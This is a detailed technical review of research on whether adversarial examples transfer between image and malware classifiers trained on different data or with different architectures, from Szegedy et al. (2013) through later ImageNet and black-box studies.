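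Rescaling all the perturbations to the same distortion could also shrink some of them. If an image needed a distortion of 0.12 to fool its source network, the formula would cut it to 0.1, and the network would probably label the image correctly again. The source networks still misclassified 100% of the amplified examples, so very few images can have needed more than 0.1.

The formula also doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the range from black to white. This probably made little difference, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and the original search could move those only inwards. A perturbation 1.7 times as long therefore usually leaves them within the range.

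### The missing comparison between random starts

As in the first test, no two networks differ only in their random initial weights. The two 100-100 networks learned from different halves of the training set, P1 and P2, and Szegedy and colleagues don't say whether both started with the same weights. If they didn't, the test can't separate the effect of different training data from the effect of different initial weights.

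To separate the effects of the disjoint data and the random start, one could train another 100-100 network on P1 from a new random start and measure transfer between it and the original. If this pair had a transfer rate of about 40% after amplification, the disjoint data would have had no effect of their own. If the rate were close to 100%, most of the fall in transfer would be due to the data.

Experiments on ordinary images show that a network's random initial weights can matter a lot. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on small photographs and on pictures of house numbers. Some pairs had the same training images in the same order but different initial weights, while others had the same initial weights but disjoint halves of the training images. They then measured how often the two networks in a pair disagreed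 on the label of an unaltered test image.

They had expected networks with the same training images to agree far more often. For networks with a test error of 10%, their results correspond to disagreement on about 10% to 11% of images when the training halves were disjoint, and on about 8% to 10% when only the random start or the order of the images differed. Most of the disagreement between networks trained on different images therefore also appears when the training images are the same. These figures are for unperturbed images, so they don't show that adversarial transfer behaves the same way, but an experimenter can't assume that a new random start has little effect.

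The two networks trained on P1 partly substitute for the missing pair. Their layer sizes differ, so they can't have had the same initial weights, yet amplified adversarial examples made for each network fooled the other 96% and 98% of the time. If changing both the random start and the layer sizes lowers the rate so little, changing the random start alone is unlikely to explain a fall to 43% or 27%. The order of the training images is also an unlikely explanation, because Szegedy and colleagues trained all their MNIST models with L-BFGS, which normally uses the whole training set at every step.

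This argument works only for the amplified examples, and it depends on a single pair of networks. At minimum distortion, the two P1 networks fooled each other 26.2% and 6.25% of the time, and the lower figure is no different from the rates between disjoint halves. The difference in training data probably explains most of the fall seen with amplified examples, but the experiment can't measure the size of its effect.

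*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* reports a later MNIST experiment with one source network and 100 targets that differ only in their initial weights. Bortsova and colleagues trained networks on eye photographs, chest X-rays and tissue samples, and compared attacks across all four combinations of same or different architecture with same or disjoint data. In all three applications, attacks between networks of the same architecture were substantially weaker when the source and target had trained on images from different patients. This supports the 2013 conclusion about data, and the experiment included the control that the 2013 test lacked.

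Using one network per condition is a separate weakness, though some evidence suggests it may not be serious. For *TREND*, the researchers trained ten copies of each of three convolutional designs from different random seeds and used every copy as a source against the other nine. The number of images that transferred varied very little among each design's 90 pairs. Small sigmoid networks trained on 30,000 digits could be less consistent, and the gap between 43% and 27% suggests that they are.

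The experiment also used only one split of the data. Szegedy and colleagues don't say how they assigned images to P1 and P2, and a different split might have given different rates. Both halves came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two networks learn from different collections of images.

### The probable sample of 256 images

Szegedy and colleagues don't state how many test images they perturbed, but it was probably 256, as in the first test. The six transfer rates at minimum distortion match 67, 16, 15, 21, 13 and 21 images out of 256 to the last printed digit. Only about a quarter of percentages with one decimal place would match a whole number of images out of 256 by chance. The one rate with two decimal places, 6.25%, is exactly 16 out of 256.

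This is an inference, and it can't be checked against the amplified rates. Those are whole percentages, and every whole percentage matches some number of images out of 256 after rounding.

If the sample was 256 images, several of the differences in the table are only a few images. The 6.25% rate for a change of layer sizes and the 5.9% rate for a change of training half differ by one image. The four rates between disjoint halves run from 5.1% (13 images) to 8.2% (21 images), which is too narrow a range to rank them.

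The more important comparison is between these rates and the baseline. Take the 5.9% from the 100-100 (P1) network to the 100-100 (P2) network, where noise caused an error of 2.4%. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n images is

√( p (1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.059 and n = 256, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6% to 9.4%, which excludes 2.4%. The network made 15 mistakes in 256 images. An error rate of 2.4% would produce about 6, and the chance of 15 or more would be roughly 1 in 600. The lowest rate, 5.1%, corresponds to 13 mistakes, and the chance of 13 or more would be about 1 in 100.

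This calculation treats the 2.4% as exact. The noise rates at a distortion of 0.06 don't correspond to whole numbers out of 256, so they may come from more images or from several random draws per image. If the 2.4% were as uncertain as a rate from a single draw on 256 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.75 points. The 3.5-point difference would then be two standard errors, which is still evidence of transfer but weaker. If Szegedy and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, the standard error of the 5.9% would be 0.24 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

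The amplified rates are reliable in either case. On 256 images, a rate of 22% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it is more than seven standard errors above the 2.7% for noise. The gap between 22% and 96% is also far too large to result from the choice of images.

The choice of images still affects the exact rates. In the experiment with 100 target networks, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* scores each adversarial example by the share of targets it fooled. The researchers made 100 examples from each of 1,000 test images. The scores of examples from the same image had an average standard deviation of only 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all examples. How well an example transfers therefore depends much more on the digit image than on the particular perturbation. A sample that happened to contain many images whose examples transfer easily would raise every rate in the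 table.

### The authors' conclusions

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples remain hard for models trained on a disjoint training set, "although their effectiveness decreases considerably". Based on both tests, they called adversarial examples "somewhat universal" and argued that the examples don't result merely from overfitting to a particular model or selection of training images.

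The results are evidence that overfitting is not the whole explanation for the perturbations, though it may be part of it. If the perturbations worked only because of accidents in P1, they would have done no better than noise on a network that wasn't trained on P1, but they did better at both sizes. The large fall in transfer after amplification, however, suggests that their effect depends partly on the particular training images.

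The paper's general claim that "a relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples transfer is harder to defend for the minimum-distortion examples, because about 2 percentage points of each transfer rate was error that the networks made even without the perturbations. The claim fits the amplified examples much better, but their perturbations are larger than those the search was designed to find.

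Szegedy and colleagues did not explain why the examples transfer between networks or training sets. They did examine why small perturbations have large effects, by calculating an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch the difference between two inputs. The limits for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000, so a tiny change to the pixels could in principle grow enormously by the last layer. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that large limits don't prove that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out.

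The reading-group notes from Carnegie Mellon, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, call this analysis "not very persuasive". The limits describe the most a layer could stretch the distance between any two inputs, while adversarial examples concern what happens close to particular images. The notes also say the networks were not overfitting in any obvious sense, since they did well on new images of the same kind.

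### Training on adversarial examples

If different networks share the same weaknesses, correcting them might make a network better at its ordinary task. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a 100-100 network. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the training set, and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples as the network changed. They regularised the network with weight decay but not dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

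The network reached a test error below 1.2%. Szegedy and colleagues compared this with 1.6% for a network of this size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. On 10,000 test images, these rates mean fewer than 120 errors, about 160 and about 130. The improvement over weight decay is probably real, at about 2.4 standard errors if the three results are treated as independent. The improvement over dropout could easily be due to chance, and the researchers called their results preliminary.

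Szegedy et al. got no improvement from training on adversarial images alone. They got one only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on them. They kept a separate pool of examples for each layer, and those for the higher layers seemed significantly more useful than those for the input. This weakens the link between the training result and the transfer tests, which concerned perturbed images. A perturbation of one network's hidden layer has no direct counterpart in a network with different layers, so its usefulness in training is weak evidence about whether adversarial images are universal.

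Szegedy and colleagues reported the trained network's error only on ordinary test images, not on new adversarial examples. In its 2014 notes, the reading group pointed out this gap and asked whether the training removed adversarial examples or just moved them.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote that the earlier procedure had never been shown to improve on dropout in a leading benchmark, partly because the L-BFGS search took too much computation for large experiments. They replaced it with a method that calculates the loss's gradient only once per image and changes every pixel by the same amount. In an MNIST network that already used dropout, adversarial training with this method lowered the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training. With adversarial training and a different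 rule for when to stop, five runs from different random seeds averaged 0.782%.

The training also reduced the network's error on adversarial examples made by the new method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Many of the old weaknesses had therefore gone, but an attacker could still find others with the same method.

Goodfellow and colleagues did not find the same advantage in perturbing hidden layers. In networks whose hidden units have no upper limit on their output, training made the outputs so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly affected them, so it was usually better to perturb the image. In networks whose units level off at a maximum, perturbing the image and the hidden layers worked about equally well. The 2013 network had sigmoid units, which can't exceed 1, so training could not weaken the effect of the perturbations by increasing the outputs without limit.

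## Later experiments that change the training data

After the 2013 split-data test, researchers tried other kinds of classifier and data from different sources. Some included the same-data comparison that the 2013 test lacked. Their results range from a few percentage points above random noise to more than 94%. Much of that range comes from differences in perturbation size and in how separate the training data really were.

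### Malware detectors trained on separate files

The earliest of these experiments appeared in 2013, the same year as Szegedy et al.'s paper. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues altered malicious PDF files so that a detector would accept them as harmless. The detector's input was a count of each of about 100 keywords in a file. Adding content to a PDF is easy, but removing it can break the file, so the attack could only raise the counts.

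Biggio and colleagues had 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. They randomly split these into two sets of 500 five times, each time training the target model on one set. They trained the source model, a classifier of the same type, on 100 files drawn from the other set. Some classifiers were neural networks and others were support vector machines (SVMs), which place the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of each class. The attack added up to 50 keywords, following the slope of the source's score towards "harmless". They then recorded how much malware the target missed when set to give false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files.

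With full access to the target, Biggio and colleagues could almost always fool a linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file. They also tested a version of the attack with an extra term that steered the altered file towards typical harmless ones. Without this term, attacks computed on the source model were only slightly less successful than attacks with full access. Neural networks mostly resisted attacks without the term, because their score is almost flat far from the boundary and gives the attack no slope to follow. Adding the term made the networks much easier to evade.

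A source model with a small, separate training set could therefore find changes that worked on the target. The experiment did not measure how much the separate data weakened the attack, because it did not include a second source model trained on the target's own files. Comparing the results with a direct attack on the target would not isolate this effect, since the source also had a fifth as many training files and, for the SVMs, its own training settings. Biggio and colleagues also altered an image of a 3 until a linear SVM labelled it 7, but they had full access to that SVM, so this did not test transfer.

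The source model was trained on the labels that the target gave to the 100 files, not on the true labels, which could have made the two models less independent. This probably made little difference, since the target labelled almost all the files correctly, and Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the true labels.

### Five disjoint subsets of MNIST

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, ran a much larger split-data test. They divided 50,000 MNIST training images into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and trained five kinds of model on each set, making 25 models:

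- a deep neural network with four convolutional layers;
- logistic regression, which for ten digits is the same kind of model as the softmax classifiers of 2013;
- a linear SVM;
- a decision tree, which classifies an image through a series of threshold tests on single pixels;
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

For each model, they perturbed all 10,000 test images and tested them on the four other models of the same kind. Logistic regressions misclassified more than 94% of each other's adversarial examples, and deep networks misclassified at least 49%. Transfer was weaker for SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

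These rates are far above the 5.1% to 8.2% that Szegedy and colleagues found between models trained on disjoint halves of the training set, but the perturbations were also much larger. For the logistic regressions and the deep networks, Papernot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, and shifted each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average minimum distortion in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment was about 0.06.

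If every pixel moved by 0.3, the distortion would also be 0.3, but the real figure was probably lower because a black pixel can't get any darker. In a second experiment with a shift of 0.25, Papernot and colleagues report an average change of 11.5%. If this is the average per pixel, a little under half the pixels moved by the full amount. The same proportion at 0.3 would give a distortion of about 0.2, more than three times the 2013 minimum and twice that of the amplified perturbations. Some of the high transfer must come from this difference in size, so we can't tell from the two sets of rates whether the models of 2016 shared more weaknesses than those of 2013.

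Differences in perturbation size also complicate the comparison between the five techniques. The SVM attack moved each image a Euclidean distance of 1.5 directly towards the decision boundary. This is a distortion of 1.5 / 28, or about 0.054, roughly a quarter of the estimate for logistic regression. The attack on decision trees changed only a few pixels, and in the second experiment its average change was 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the others. Papernot and colleagues suggest that SVMs resist transfer because of their wide margins and that decision trees resist it because they have no gradient, but smaller perturbations could explain at least part of both results.

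Papernot and colleagues call transfer between models of the same kind "intra-technique" transferability, which they define as covering models with "different parameter initializations or datasets". This definition combines two of the changes that the 2013 paper did not separate. For most of the techniques, this matters little. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees have no weights to initialise, and the starting point hardly matters for logistic regression and linear SVMs because their losses are convex. The rate of more than 94% for logistic regression is therefore a fairly clean measurement of transfer when only the data change, although only for large perturbations of a simple model.

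The random start matters for deep networks, and Papernot and colleagues trained only one network on each subset. Their rate of at least 49% may therefore combine the effects of new data and a new random start, like the 2013 rates.

In the second experiment, they trained one model of each kind on the full 50,000 images and tested its adversarial examples on every kind of model. All the models had the same training data, so the results concern generalisation across models. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates of 47.20% to 89.29%, and the deep network was the hardest, at 0.82% to 38.27%. These ranges include each model's errors on its own adversarial examples, so the highest rate from a different kind of model may be lower. Logistic regression's examples transferred well, fooling the SVM 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%.

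### Source models trained on the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues also attacked image classifiers on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services. They uploaded the MNIST training images, and each service trained a classifier by its own method. Both classifiers labelled about 92% of ordinary test digits correctly. The only information the researchers used about each classifier was the label it returned for each image they submitted.

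Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) asked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to label 100 MNIST test images. They trained a source model on each classifier's answers, used it to generate altered images that would reveal more of the classifier's decision boundary, asked for labels again and retrained. After 800 queries, adversarial examples computed on a logistic-regression source, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 per pixel, fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

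These rates are evidence that an attacker doesn't need the target's training set or weights, but they are much weaker evidence that adversarial examples generalise across training sets. In the 2013 test, each network learned from its own images and their true labels, so any shared weakness had to arise in each network separately. Here the source model learned from the target's outputs, including its outputs on images that the researchers had designed to explore its boundary. The two models may therefore have similar boundaries simply because one was trained to copy the other.

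Training the source and target on different images does not make them independent. The source's first 100 images came from the MNIST test set, which the target had never seen, but the target labelled them, so the labels carried information about it. How much information such labels carry depends on the images. Biggio and colleagues used ordinary files that the target nearly always classified correctly, so its labels were almost the same as the true ones. Papernot and colleagues used mostly altered digits, for which the target's label is more likely to differ from the original.

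When the source was a deep network, raising the number of queries from 800 to 6,400 increased the error of Amazon's classifier from 87.44% to 96.78% and that of Google's from 84.50% to 97.17%. The additional labels from the target probably made the source a better copy of it, though a larger training set could also have helped by itself.

The attack on Amazon's model might have worked almost as well with a source model trained without Amazon's answers. Papernot and colleagues found in the company's documentation that its service used logistic regression. In their split-data test, they had trained logistic regressions on separate sets of images with true labels, and adversarial examples made for one model fooled another more than 94% of the time at the same perturbation limit.

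### Adding a same-data control

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, ran an experiment that came much closer to providing what the 2013 test lacked. They gave the source and target models the same architecture and varied the share of training images the two had in common from 0% to 100%, in steps of 25 points. To keep the number of images constant, they trained each model on only half of the original set, which for MNIST is 30,000 images. The two models train on separate halves at 0% overlap and on the same half at 100%.

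The 100% case, in which the training data are the same, is the control for the 0% case. The researchers measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy, which excludes errors the target already made on unperturbed inputs.

Richards and colleagues found that a lack of shared data can significantly reduce transfer. However, transfer did not rise steadily with the amount of shared data, and the pattern varied between datasets. They had expected an attacker with more of the target's data to have more success.

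Their results don't completely isolate the effect of the training images, because the models could also learn different classes. Each model learned half of a dataset's classes, such as 50 of the 100 in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The researchers varied how many classes the source and target shared. Perturbations made using a source that can't recognise some of the target's classes may have little effect on the target. Richards and colleagues therefore developed an attack that randomly ignores some of the source's classes at each step, so that the perturbation doesn't rely on any one of them. This made the attacker's success more predictable.

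Like the medical experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, this study supports the 2013 conclusion that training models on separate data reduces transfer, but it also suggests that the size of the reduction varies by dataset.

### Images from different search engines

In all the split-data tests above, the source and target models were trained on samples from the same collection. An attacker who gathers images independently would probably get a different mixture of subjects, backgrounds and picture quality. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* by collecting one set of images through Bing and another through Google. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and class balance, the three things they varied.

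They built both sets for three tasks, which were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. After removing duplicates and unsuitable pictures by hand, they kept 10,000 images per set. They then fine-tuned three existing networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11, on each set at four levels of class balance, giving 24 models per task. They used seven attacks to generate adversarial examples from every model and tested them on all 24.

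Architecture had the most visible effect. Attacks worked much better when the source and target models shared an architecture, even if one was trained on Bing images and the other on Google images, so changing the image source alone was not enough to prevent transfer. When the architectures differed, most attacks had little success.

It is harder to tell how much changing the data source reduced transfer, because Alecci and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of data source, architecture and balance. When all three matched, the model used to craft the adversarial examples was also the target, so the test measured a direct attack rather than transfer. As in Szegedy et al. (2013), no two networks differed only in their random starting weights.

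Their separate analysis of the image source doesn't fill this gap, because it compares Bing-to-Google attacks with Google-to-Bing attacks, and both use mismatched sources. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained models were more successful, but those models were also less accurate on ordinary images, which may have made them easier to fool. For cats and dogs, the researchers describe the two distributions of success rates as almost overlapping, yet this is the task for which they report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The test supports only the claim that the direction of the attack can matter, not that using different sources lowers transfer.

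The Bing and Google models were probably not fully independent either. Fine-tuning starts from a network already trained on other images, so models with the same architecture probably began with the same weights. Alecci and colleagues also removed duplicates within each set but not between the two, so some pictures may have appeared in both.

Class balance had a clearer effect. In the most uneven training sets, one class had 875 images and the other had 3,500. When the classes were men and women, the strongest of the seven attacks always made target models trained on these sets misclassify the rarer class as the more common one, whatever the balance of the source model's training data. Causing the opposite error was very difficult. A model trained on four times as many examples of one class may favour that class whenever an image is unclear, so high transfer in one direction could be partly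 due to the target's bias rather than to a weakness it shares with the source.

### Perturbations learned from paintings and X-rays

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) went further in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* by using paintings, comics or chest X-rays as training data. They trained a generator, a network that takes an image and returns a perturbed version, to make changes that caused a fixed classifier to misclassify these images. They then applied the generator to ImageNet photographs and tested the results on ImageNet classifiers. They report fooling rates of up to about 99% with changes of at most 10 levels per colour value on the 256-level scale.

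In most of the experiments, the fixed classifier and the targets had all been trained on ImageNet, and only the generator was trained on different images, so that figure does not measure transfer between models trained on unrelated data. The high rates show that an attacker can find effective perturbations without any of the target's images, provided that the attacker has a network that was trained on them.

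In one experiment, Naseer and colleagues changed the source model's training data by replacing the ImageNet classifier with ChexNet, a network for chest X-rays whose labels are unrelated to ImageNet's categories. The next table gives the share of photographs whose predicted label changed, with the same limit of 10 levels.

| Images used to train the generator | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
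|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise) | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

All the generators did better than noise, but by widely varying margins. When the source model and the generator were both trained on X-rays, the rates for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were only 3.9 and 3.5 percentage points above noise, while the rate for VGG-19 was 17.2 points above. Training the generator on comics instead, with the same source model, raised all three margins, to between 14.8 and 24.9 points. The images used to compute a perturbation therefore matter separately from the images used to train the source model. The 2013 test did not vary the images used to compute perturbations.

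A generator trained on paintings against an ImageNet network, ResNet-152, had much higher rates, 85.9% on VGG-19 and 75.2% on DenseNet-121. Replacing ResNet-152 with ChexNet as the source network cut these rates to 47.1% and 29.0%, if the perturbation limit was the same. The two source networks have different architectures, so the training data may not explain the whole fall. If ChexNet started from weights trained on ImageNet, as medical image networks often do, its training also included some of the targets' data.

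### Altered versions of the same images

Even with the same original images, two models can learn from different data if one of them trains on altered copies. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, used this to study how a shift in the source model's training data affects transfer. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed the source's training data in four ways:

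- *Cutout* hides a random part of each image.
- *Mixup* blends two images and their labels.
- *Cutmix* pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion.
- *Label smoothing* leaves the images alone but moves some of the probability in each label from the correct class to the others.

They expected the shift to reduce *gradient similarity*. A model's input gradient is the direction in which a small change to the image raises its loss fastest. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the source and target at the same image, their similarity is

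(g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When it is high, a step that harms the source should also harm the target.

The source network was a ResNet18. With ordinary training, adversarial examples made with it fooled a ResNet50 79.9% of the time when each pixel value could change by at most 8 levels out of 255. The table gives the rates after each change to the source network's training data. Mixup, for example, was applied to 10% of the images in the weakest setting and 90% in the strongest.

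| Change to the source's training data | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 57.1% | 31.3% |
| Cutmix | 46.4% | 19.5% |
| Label smoothing | 47.5% | 50.7% |

The average gradient similarity between the source and a VGG16 target also fell, from 0.141 with ordinary training to 0.103 with cutout and between 0.035 and 0.047 with the other three methods. The methods that altered the labels had a larger effect than cutout, which hides part of the image. Label smoothing leaves the images unchanged, yet it cut transfer by about 30 percentage points. Such results are therefore a poor guide to transfer between two models trained on different images with ordinary labels.

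Zhang and colleagues found that, against VGG16 targets, a source model trained with the same alterations as the target usually transferred less well than an ordinary source, so mismatched data does not seem to be the whole explanation. When the target was trained with mixup, its gradient similarity was 0.160 with a mixup-trained source and only 0.038 with an ordinary one. Yet the ordinary source fooled it more often, 69% of the time against 54%. The ordinary source also did better with cutmix (79% against 55%) and label smoothing (72% against 47%). The matching source did slightly better only with cutout, at 79% against 76%.

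Zhang and colleagues explain such results with a second property, *smoothness*, meaning how little a model's input gradient changes as the image changes. On a smooth source model, the gradient at the original image stays accurate farther from that image, so a larger perturbation can still go in a useful direction. Across their source models, gradient similarity and smoothness together accounted for between 69% and 92% of the variation in transfer rates, depending on the dataset, target and perturbation limit.

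This also helps to explain the "little robustness" in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. They treat adversarial training as another shift away from ordinary images. Training with small perturbations made the source model much smoother and reduced gradient similarity only slightly, and transfer improved. On CIFAR-10, the transfer rate rose from 79.9% to 87.8% for the ResNet50 target and from 71.4% to 82.7% for VGG16. It fell slightly for DenseNet121, from 93.0% to 92.2%. With larger training perturbations, smoothness stopped improving while similarity continued to fall, and transfer declined.

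## Later experiments that change the architecture or training method

Szegedy et al. (2013) did not compare models that differed only in their random starting weights. Later researchers came closer to making that comparison, then tested whether adversarial examples transferred between much larger networks.

### Changing only the random seed

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve MNIST networks with the same design and training set. The networks differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights, the units that dropout switched off and the images in each training batch. They used maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums.

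Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples were quirks of individual networks that would cancel out when the networks were combined. They built an ensemble of twelve networks, which gives one joint label per image, and made adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by at most 0.25. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples computed on all twelve networks together and 87.9% of those computed on just one of them.

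The 87.9% is not a transfer rate, because the ensemble included the attacked network, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not report results for the other eleven on their own. Still, the attack must have affected many of those eleven. If the ensemble averaged its members' probabilities, as ensembles usually do, the attacked network contributed only a twelfth of the result, too little to override eleven networks that gave the right digit a high probability.

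The perturbations were also up to four times as large as the average minimum distortion of about 0.06 in Szegedy et al. (2013). The ensemble test therefore provides little evidence about minimum-distortion examples, which often failed to transfer in the 2013 experiments even between networks trained on the same images.

### Untargeted transfer between ImageNet networks

All of the 2013 transfer figures come from MNIST. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* tested transfer between five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. ResNets have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layers that follow. The test used 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly, so every target had a clean error of zero.

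They report the percentage of adversarial examples that each target model still labelled correctly. The transfer rates in the next table are 100 minus those figures, in per cent, and are for untargeted examples. Distortion is in levels on the 256-level scale, and the last row gives the errors caused by random noise of about the same size.

| Source (distortion) | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
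|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (22.8) | 100 | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 |
| ResNet-101 (23.8) | 81 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 (22.9) | 77 | 80 | 100 | 79 | 82 |
| VGG-16 (22.5) | 78 | 83 | 83 | 100 | 95 |
| GoogLeNet (22.6) | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise (23.6) | 16.9 | 14.5 | 21.7 | 26.4 | 33.2 |

The transfer rates between different networks average about 80%, far above the errors caused by noise. With only 100 images, a rate near 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so many of the differences between cells could be due to chance.

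These perturbations are about 14 times as large as those that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool AlexNet. When the researchers tested distortions of only 1.2 to 1.6 levels, each source network still misclassified all of its own examples, but the transfer rates fell to between 0% and 16%, averaging about 8%. Noise of 4.9 levels, three or four times as large, caused errors of 0.7% to 2.6%, so even the small perturbations transferred better than noise on average. The 2013 finding therefore also holds for large photographic networks, but most examples don't transfer when the distortion is close to the smallest that fools the source network.

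The researchers also tried a cruder attack, a single step along the source network's gradient with about the same distortion, and it transferred no worse. It fooled the source networks slightly less often, 95% to 99% of the time, but its transfer rates ranged from 75% to 93% and averaged about 82%.

### Targeted examples rarely keep their target

The 2013 tests counted an adversarial example as transferring if another model gave it any wrong label, even though the example was optimised to get a chosen label. A stricter test is whether the other model also gives it the chosen label.

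*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* used a target label chosen by hand for each photograph to be far in meaning from the correct one. Every source network gave the target label to all the examples made from it, but the other networks gave it to only 0% to 4% of them. When the distortion was raised from about 23 to 31 levels, the highest rate among the other networks was still only 5%.

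Different networks nevertheless tend to make the same mistakes when the attacker doesn't choose the label. When both networks in a pair misclassified an untargeted example computed on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, although each ImageNet image has 999 possible wrong labels.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that different models often make the same mistakes on adversarial examples from MNIST. They computed examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which recognises a class by how close an image is to a stored centre. If the nine wrong digits were equally likely, two models would agree about 11% of the time by chance, but the real baseline is probably higher because some digits are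 easier to confuse than others.

An attacker can thus often cause an error on an unseen network and sometimes predict which error, but usually can't choose the error by attacking a single source network.

### Attacking several models at once

The researchers behind *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* had more success with targeted examples when they attacked four of their five networks together and used the fifth as the target. If pᵢ(x′) is the probability that source i gives to the chosen label, the attack is

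minimise −log( Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x′) ) + λ d(x, x′)

where d is the distortion and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The researchers weighted the four sources equally. They set λ to zero and controlled the distortion through the size of the optimiser's steps.

When ResNet-152 was left out of the attack, it gave the chosen label to 38% of the examples. The rate was 43% for ResNet-101, 46% for ResNet-50, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet when each of those was left out. The distortion of about 30 levels can't explain the improvement, because examples made from a single network with about the same distortion reached at most 5%. Similarity between networks probably raised the rates for the ResNets. When one ResNet was the target, the other two were among the sources, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no similar network in the group.

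Untargeted examples computed to fool four networks at once can't depend on the peculiarities of one, and they fooled the fifth network 94% to 100% of the time. Their distortion was 17 to 18 levels, less than that of the single-source examples, which transferred 61% to 95% of the time.

The researchers then submitted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service with its own set of labels. They knew neither its model nor its training data. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the photograph for 57% of the targeted examples computed on VGG-16 and 76% of those computed on four networks. Its labels were close to the chosen target for 2% of the first group and 18% of the second.

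The researchers judged these labels by eye, and their Clarifai figures have no noise baseline. Noise of 28 levels, slightly less than the distortion of the four-network examples, made the five ImageNet networks wrong 21% to 45% of the time. The size of the changes could therefore account for some of Clarifai's errors. Size is a much less likely explanation for the labels close to the target, since noise never produced the target label on any of the five networks.

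### Architecture families

That experiment used five networks, three of them ResNets, so it could show little about whether similar architectures share more adversarial examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 ImageNet models from seven families. They made adversarial examples on each model and tried them on the other 17, giving 306 source-target pairs. The families included VGG networks, ResNets, Inception networks (which include GoogLeNet), DenseNets (which connect each layer in a block to all the later ones) and MobileNets (small networks for phones).

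Most examples transferred only within the source model's own family, but VGG's transferred well to all the other models. Su and colleagues suggest that an attacker could work out a hidden model's architecture by seeing which family's examples fool it.

The earlier ImageNet figures are partly consistent with this. VGG-16's examples fooled the three ResNets about 81% of the time on average, the same rate as examples from the other ResNets, while GoogLeNet's examples fooled them only 63% of the time. But the ResNets' examples fooled GoogLeNet 82% to 89% of the time, so examples with large perturbations can still transfer well between model families.

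The models' accuracy ranged from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet, a network that another program had designed. Su and colleagues drew from 1,000 photographs and excluded those that the source model misclassified, but not those that only the target model misclassified. They therefore ran a second test with the 327 photographs that all 18 models labelled correctly. The results were consistent with the main ones, so errors on unperturbed photographs are unlikely to have caused the family pattern.

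### Adversarially trained sources

Changing the training method can affect transfer as much as changing the architecture. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial examples computed on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, and examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The adversarially trained network had a lower error rate, 17.9%, on examples computed on itself. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so the one-step attack evidently missed many of the network's weaknesses.

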